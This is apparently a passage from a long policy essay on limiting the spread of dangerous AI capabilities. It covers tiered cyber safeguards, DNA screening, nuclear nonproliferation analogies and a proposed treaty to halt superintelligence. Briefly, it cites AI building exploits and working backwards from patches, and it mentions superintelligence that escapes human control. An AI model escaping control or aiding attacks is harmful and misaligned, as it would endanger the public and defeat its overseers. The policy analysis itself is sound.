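In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to around 200 (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Most hospitals, town councils and small software companies never had access. Many benefited indirectly, since anyone who installs the new Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes, but Mozilla would not fix a hospital's own booking system.

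Anthropic's public models were of limited help with this kind of work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that their safeguards block most cybersecurity tasks, because attackers use the same skills. On October 6, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, the company opened its strongest models to more security professionals, in three tiers with progressively weaker safeguards. In one test of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards in the first tier, which is meant for purely defensive work, blocked 46 of 50 tasks. In the second tier they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A small security team that did not qualify for the second tier may have got more help from GLM-5.3 than from Anthropic's models.

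### Inputs that stay scarce

Some of the inputs an attacker needs besides a model do not get cheaper as algorithms improve. Sytsma argues that governments will do better in the long run by controlling these inputs than by controlling models.

The leading candidate for a defence against biological attacks is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence. A company can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Many of the largest companies have done this voluntarily since 2009. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, and it affects far fewer people than a rule on AI would.

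The rules on DNA screening remain weak. In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework directing researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. As of early 2026, no American law required every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Britain had voluntary guidance, and the European Commission had proposed binding rules in December 2025. As long as screening is optional in some countries, companies that screen must pay for it and can lose customers to those that don't.

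Screening can also fail. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The companies might have been more suspicious of a customer they didn't know, but the result suggests that screening was much weaker in practice than on paper.

AI can weaken screening further, although in one case defenders used a head start well. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software failed to recognise them. They had kept the discovery confidential while the software's makers prepared an update. After the update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Only a few companies make such software, so a small group could fix most of the problem before the public heard of it. Hospitals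 and open-source projects have no similarly small group that could make fixes for all of them.

Hacking requires fewer scarce inputs, but criminals still need to get paid. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell by about a third in 2024, to $814 million, as police disrupted the leading gangs and more victims refused to pay. Victims with good backups can refuse much more easily. Such measures reduce the reward for an attack, however capable the attacker's model is. They would not deter a group that wants to cause damage for its own sake.

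### If the head start is too short

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) questions whether holding back a model achieves much when dangerous groups will soon have something similar. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares the harm expected if a developer publishes a model with the harm expected if it restricts access. The part of the harm that remains under restriction depends on

F(λ) = λ / (λ + ρ)

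Here λ is the rate at which adversaries get the capability anyway, and ρ is the yearly discount rate for future harm. Suppose ρ is 10%. If adversaries would wait five years on average, λ is 0.2 and F is 0.67, so restriction removes a third of this harm. If they would wait only six months, λ is 2 and F is 0.95, so restriction removes just 5%. The case for withholding a capability is therefore weaker when it spreads faster, and restriction may also deprive some defenders of the model in the meantime.

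This calculation counts only the benefit of postponing harm. Toner's case depends on defenders using the delay to reduce the harm permanently. Six months of delay would be worth far more than 5% if hospitals used it to replace their oldest systems, but hardly more than 5% if they did nothing.

Some attackers also had help from AI before GLM-5.3 was available. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence institute, cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who had been preparing a mass attack with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that they had developed the exploit with AI help. For that level of skill, the buffer had run out while Anthropic's partners were still using Mythos Preview to look for flaws.

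### If defenders do not act

Governments issued warnings during the head start. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in late June the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies called for a whole-of-society response to models they expected within months. GLM-5.3's weights appeared about two months later. Organisations usually take roughly that long to install half of their urgent fixes, and redesigning a network takes longer.

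Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. People may not understand the threat or agree on what to do about it. They may also lack money and staff, or depend on other countries that do nothing. Open-source software has most of these problems. Companies all over the world rely on it, but the person who has to write a fix may be an unpaid volunteer.

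Flaws can be fixed much faster when the code's owner controls the repair. Anthropic reports that companies used its public Claude Opus 4.7 model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks. Paying maintainers or lending them engineers might therefore do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws for them.

### If fixes help attackers

Attackers can also work backwards from a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox in as little as 12 hours. If organisations take 55 days to install half of their urgent fixes, many remain exposed for weeks after a fix reveals the flaw. The usual practice of withholding the technical details for about 45 days after a fix offers little protection when a model can work them out from the repaired code.

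Leaving flaws unfixed would be worse, because the growing number of duplicates suggests that other people will find many of them anyway. It makes more sense to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it. Browsers can update themselves within days, but a hospital may have to test each update on equipment that patients depend on. Anthropic therefore also recommends precautions that do not depend on any particular fix, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough records of network activity.

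AI can speed up repairs, but The Hacker News notes that patches written by AI can introduce new security flaws, so someone still has to review them.

### Whether stronger models make up the difference

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could stay ahead if frontier models find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. Defenders have better models than most criminals. They can also examine their own source code and fix a flaw once for millions of users.

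But an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a weaker model could find, and a stronger model has an independent 98% chance of finding each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attacks often have to combine several flaws, so removing most flaws still makes an attack harder and more expensive.

Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI's attacks with GLM-5.3 still worked on it. They did not work on Chrome. A stronger model seems to help defenders most when they also have many engineers, a well-designed product and a fast way to deliver updates.

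In biology, a better model could help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but it could not test the vaccine on thousands of people or fill the vials. If AI cut the design work from three months to one day, an 11-month project would still take eight months, which is longer than the five-month lag.

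## Whether nuclear-style nonproliferation could work for AI

If defenders cannot finish in time, the alternative is to keep a capability from spreading for much longer than a few months. Governments have done this with nuclear weapons far more successfully than most experts expected. Whether they could do the same with AI depends on why nuclear nonproliferation worked.

### Why only nine countries have nuclear weapons

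Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963. President Kennedy, in *The President's News Conference* (1963), said he feared there would be ten by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb. He was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests and warning what might happen without one. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute.

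Scarce material only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. But scarcity cannot explain why so many rich countries never built a bomb, when Pakistan and North Korea did so with far less money. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation*, the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud writes that two dozen countries keep some of the necessary technology as a hedge.

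Inspections explain some of the rest. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But under the basic agreement, inspectors see only what a government declares. After discovering in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme, the agency wrote stricter rules, which 140 states have accepted. Even so, Robichaud thinks a careful and patient cheater would probably succeed.

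The United States made the bomb less useful to its allies by promising to defend those that went without it, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Threats also made seeking the bomb riskier. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. But Robichaud thinks the main reason the bomb didn't spread further is that the vast majority of governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, similarly finds that Sweden, Switzerland, Australia, Japan and West Germany explored nuclear weapons but had no clear motive to continue.

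Alliances, sanctions and norms work on governments, which have territory to defend and trade to lose, but they would do little to restrain a terrorist group. No terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon, most likely because fissile material is scarce. Keeping AI from terrorists would therefore have to rely mainly on restricting a scarce input, but this is where AI least resembles nuclear weapons.

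The nuclear controls also had time to improve. At first, France and China refused to join the treaty, and it had no effective way to verify compliance. India's 1974 test led exporting countries to agree on common rules, and the discovery of Iraq's programme led to the stricter inspections. Robichaud concludes that weak early rules on AI would be no reason to despair. But nuclear programmes usually took years, so governments had decades to correct their mistakes, whereas open-weight models have matched some dangerous frontier capabilities within months.

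Nuclear restraint may not last either. DW reports that SIPRI's researchers see more governments relying on nuclear weapons for their defence again.

### The Khan network, the Soviet germ programme and EternalBlue

In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan stole plans for uranium enrichment equipment from Urenco, a European company. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that this slowed the spread of nuclear weapons overall, although most accounts treat it as a disaster for nonproliferation. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. By one estimate, Pakistan took six years to get its version working, while countries that developed simpler equipment themselves took two on average. Khan's customers inherited the same problems. The trade in parts also exposed them, because American and British intelligence had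 infiltrated the network. They intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003.

The argument is convincing for Libya, which gave up its programme that year. It is weaker for Pakistan, which built a bomb, and for North Korea, which chose a better design and learned to make the parts at home. Nobody knows how fast Iran's programme would have advanced without Khan.

A stolen AI training recipe is somewhat like A.Q. Khan's centrifuge plans, since the thief still has to make it work. Stolen weights are an already trained model, and they can be sent electronically, so there is no physical shipment to intercept.

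The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no agency to carry out inspections (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's size only after scientists began to defect in 1989, and Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992. The United States had meanwhile ended its own offensive programme and complied with the treaty for nearly two decades while the Soviet Union violated it.

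Software spreads more easily than either. The WannaCry attackers used National Security Agency code called EternalBlue, which let anyone who had it exploit a software flaw without having to find the flaw themselves. A month later, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and, by a White House estimate, caused about $10 billion of damage. Criminals also used it to make other people's computers generate cryptocurrency.

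EternalBlue is the closest of these precedents to a model whose weights have leaked. But one Microsoft update protected any computer that installed it against EternalBlue, while no single update could protect a computer against a model that can look for new flaws.

### How AI compares with earlier weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Hacking tools | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
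| Chokepoint | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Dangerous samples, synthetic DNA and practical skill | None that governments can easily control | Many chips to train a frontier model, few to run a published one |
| Civilian use | Electricity, with a fairly clear line between power and bombs | Medicine and research, in similar laboratories | Testing one's own defences | Almost any office or research work |
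| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Microbes reproduce, but using them takes skill | Instant | Instant for anyone who has the weights |
| Cost trend | Still too high for any known non-state group | DNA synthesis has become much cheaper | Falling, partly because of AI | Falling severalfold a year for a fixed capability |
| Verifiability | Inspectors can measure declared material but have missed secret sites | No inspectorate, and weapons work can look like vaccine research | Very poor | Satellites can find large clusters but not see what they compute |
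| Demand | Few governments | Very few governments or groups | Many governments and criminals | Nearly every government and large company |

The row on civilian use may be the hardest to apply to AI. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run nuclear power stations on imported fuel without the processes that a bomb requires, so another government can offer it help with generating electricity in return for a promise not to use those processes. An AI model has no separate peaceful mode, since the same system might help a chemist design a drug and a terrorist design a poison.

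How much governments want a weapon matters as much as the technology. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that arms control works best for weapons that governments do not value very highly. Nearly all countries have renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but some countries keep them because they are much more useful politically. An agreement is also more likely to succeed if its rules are simple, each side can check the other's compliance and few countries need to take part.

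By these standards AI is a poor candidate, since governments and companies expect so much from it. The number of countries that need to take part depends on the goal. Together, the United States and China could do a great deal to restrain frontier AI development. To keep an older capability from criminals, they would need the cooperation of every country where someone might rent a server.

Governments have mostly not tried to stop one another from acquiring hacking tools, but they have sometimes agreed to limit how they use them. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not use hacking to steal commercial secrets. Within about three years, American officials accused China of breaking the promise. Such an agreement is easier to reach than a ban on possession, but it does nothing to stop criminals, who are not parties to it.

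### The case for treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They do not try to keep it from China, because they think securing AI companies against a superpower's spies would take years and drive away talent, since at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

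Under one plan, sellers of advanced chips would need licences naming the recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, where cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still there. Chips could also be designed to need regular authorisation to keep working and to connect only to chips on an approved list.

The second part is information security. Companies would protect their weights well enough to stop terrorist groups and employees who want to release them on principle. Governments would also agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

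Finally, developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what still gets through and check the identity of scientists who need more access. If a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the law would presume that its developer was partly responsible.

Hendrycks and colleagues give good reason to think rivals might cooperate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russia's nuclear material because it would have been in danger if terrorists had obtained any. China has just as much reason as the United States to fear a terrorist with an AI virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not claim that any one barrier is perfect. Extra features on chips, for example, are meant only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

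They expect too much from restricting chips. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its performance on tests, and infer that restricting chips would substantially limit terrorists. But the correlation concerns training, and a terrorist can run a model that someone else has trained. Licensing would improve on current rules by putting an eight-chip server on record. An ordinary-looking start-up could still rent that server, and knowing the server's location would not reveal anything about the model it was running.

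Nonproliferation would therefore have to rely mainly on the ban on publishing weights. Governments may have little time left to agree on one, because leading models already beat experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and open-weight models have generally been only months behind.

### The case against the nuclear framework

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison altogether in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers already trade them, and export controls give China a reason to develop its own.

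They also think that having even one old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI, like that of electricity or the combustion engine, depends on how good it is and how well people use it. They would rather strengthen the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications, and set standards for AI in each field.

Horowitz and Kahn are persuasive about competition between countries but less so about criminals. For criminals, a capability can have a threshold, because a model either can or cannot break into a particular hospital's network without expert help. Product standards bind companies that sell to the public, but a gang running a downloaded model would ignore them. It was also easier to argue that the dangers might be hypothetical when the article appeared in June 2025. The Korean break-ins have since made that harder to argue about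 hacking, though the evidence on biological weapons is still thin.

Even so, their view of controls is close to Toner's. They accept that export controls can give a government time before competitors catch up, and say the main question is how to use that time.

Toner adapts the nuclear comparison by imagining that nuclear technology kept improving, so that a bomb needed less and less uranium at lower and lower levels of enrichment. At first, governments could watch the few sites with large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

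Suppose the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell as fast as the cost of an AI capability, which by Tadepalli's cautious estimate falls 2.5-fold a year. If a bomb needed 10 kilograms at first, after ten years it would need about a gram, roughly the amount in a few wheelbarrows of soil.

In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared that the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five, which would let many more countries build them. AI costs fall that much in a year or two, even by Tadepalli's estimate.

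Toner's example understates the problem in one respect, because it covers only people who build the weapon themselves. In AI, somebody with plenty of "uranium" can also make the finished product and give everyone a copy, which nobody can do with a bomb. But the example may overstate the problem if the cost of AI stops falling so fast.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

To explore what governments would have to do if a weapon of mass destruction became that easy to make, Bostrom imagines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. (No such method exists.) The physicist who found it could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. If the government closed physics departments, the banned students would try to guess the reason,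 and some would succeed. Scientists abroad would find the method independently. And no one could remove all the glass and metal from the world.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He says it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

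Threats of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would destroy a city even if they were certain to get caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

To stop all of them, a state might need what Bostrom calls a High-tech Panopticon. Everyone would wear a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI would watch the recordings and alert an official to suspicious behavior, and the official could send the police. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Every country would have to take part, because one unpoliced country could be enough for a disaster.

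Bostrom says safety might require this in the worst case, but warns that a despot could use the system to prevent any rebellion. He also warns that a world government strong enough to impose it might come under the control of people who would abuse its power, with no rival left to correct it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody had produced data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that planning around extreme but very unlikely cases leads to bad policy, as it does in law. His demand for data is fair. AI-assisted break-ins by amateurs would count as evidence, but a few cases do not establish a trend, and so far the damage has been far smaller than the loss of a city.

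Whether AI calls for anything like the Panopticon depends on what else an attacker needs. In the thought experiment, every home has the other ingredients. A biological attack still requires a laboratory and dangerous materials, so a government can monitor those instead of everyone. Bostrom also suggests targeted measures like this, such as letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. If AI and cheaper equipment removed the need for a proper laboratory, the choice would become much harder.

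### The claim that only not building works

All these schemes assume that at least one developer has the dangerous capability. Someone who accepts that controls only delay its spread may conclude that the only sure way to prevent that spread is for no one to build the capability. There would then be no weights to steal or publish, no answers to distil, and no demonstration that such a model is possible.

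But one developer's restraint achieves little if others are working on the same thing. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, the world would still have had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. The claim holds only if everybody refrains, including people who start years later, when building the model is cheaper. Not building is therefore also a form of nonproliferation, in which nobody is allowed to have the capability, rather than a few developers.

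A complete ban does have an advantage, since Lamberth and Scharre find that countries at war have usually complied with total bans on a weapon better than with rules that allow its use in some circumstances.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted such a ban for MIRI. They mainly want to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses humans at everything and escapes their control, a danger that Toner sets aside. They expect a halt to limit misuse too. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

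| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in a monitored facility |
| Research that advances general AI or undermines monitoring | Banned |

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could again train a model like DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Existing models would remain in use, and the coalition would allow specialised AI, such as software for self-driving cars.

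The ban on research is the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues call it regrettable but necessary, because better algorithms would defeat any limit on computing. If the computing needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, the time until a banned training run shrinks to an unmonitored one is

t = ln(10²⁴ / 10²²) ÷ ln g

Scher and colleagues use a threefold fall, which gives 4.2 years. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate gives 2.6 years. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

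Even with no new research, inspectors might never notice a small cluster breaking the rules. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier example, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in 18 days. In a year they could carry out 2 × 10²³ operations, which the rules forbid without approval.

### Objections to a halt

Verification would be difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. It adds that no test can yet establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities, so an inspector could not certify a model as harmless. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them, gather intelligence on them and protect whistleblowers.

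The Soviet biological programme is a discouraging precedent, since it employed about that many people and stayed largely hidden until some of them defected. AI agents also do some of the research now. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments should act before models could automate much of AI development, because after that, controls would have to be more invasive and cover running models as well as training them. Results like TasteVal's suggest that this point is close or has already passed. Limits on training also would not remove dangerous models that are already public, such as GLM-5.3.

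A country might also defect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) distinguishes governments that hide a weapons programme from those that hedge by building up their technology legally under a civilian programme. Hedging would be easy in AI, because a country could keep large monitored data centres, expel the inspectors one day and start training the next. Scher and colleagues concede this risk. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but would also end most of the benefits of AI.

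Treaty members would respond to a defector with sanctions and, if those failed, by disrupting its AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects even without a treaty. But sabotaging a nuclear-armed country's project could start a war, so the threat may be credible only in an extreme emergency.

Scher and colleagues' better reply is that no government would gain from building a superintelligence that nobody could control, so leaders who believed in that danger would have a selfish reason to comply. This reply is much weaker for misuse, because an excellent hacking model is useful to the government that has it, even if a similar model in criminal hands harms everyone.

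A halt would also give up the benefits of better models, including for defence. Mythos Preview, which helped Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws, would probably not exist. Scher and colleagues answer that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that people accept nowhere near that much risk from any other technology. If that estimate is even roughly right, giving up those benefits looks reasonable. Someone who expects AI mainly to increase familiar kinds of crime, as Lambert does, has much less reason to support a halt.

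They also argue that adaptation may not be enough, because some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers are likely to have the new capability before defenders have finished preparing. The experience with open-source software after Mythos Preview supports the second point, though the damage so far has been limited.

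Finally, the treaty would concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and supervise data centres, under a council whose first members would be the United States and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar complaint about proposals for clubs of advanced countries, which critics say would deepen global inequality as the nuclear system did. Scher and colleagues think the alternative is worse, because without a halt, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and transparency to prevent abuse. Their comparison is only as strong as the case that superintelligence is coming soon, because otherwise the treaty would impose surveillance without averting a real danger.

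### International efforts in late 2026

No treaty in force limits which AI models a country's companies may train or publish. The United States and China took the most important recent step, a much smaller one, when they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), scheduled the next exchange for November and promised a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents.

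Klyman and Piliero proposed something similar in 2024, based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which required each navy to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggested that governments could similarly notify each other of AI accidents or the start of very large training runs. A channel like this could help contain a crisis, but it would not stop anyone from obtaining a model.

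A stronger agreement may not be possible until the United States and China see the danger differently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes one analyst's view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower knew the other could destroy it. The United States and China have no such shared view of AI. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts told ABC News that AI was a risk to both countries but that competition between them loomed.

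They could start with an agreement not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose for virology. This would require much less trust than a halt to training, because publication is public and each government could see whether the other's companies had complied. The hard part would be agreeing on which models to cover, since a company might not know what its model can do until after it has published the weights.
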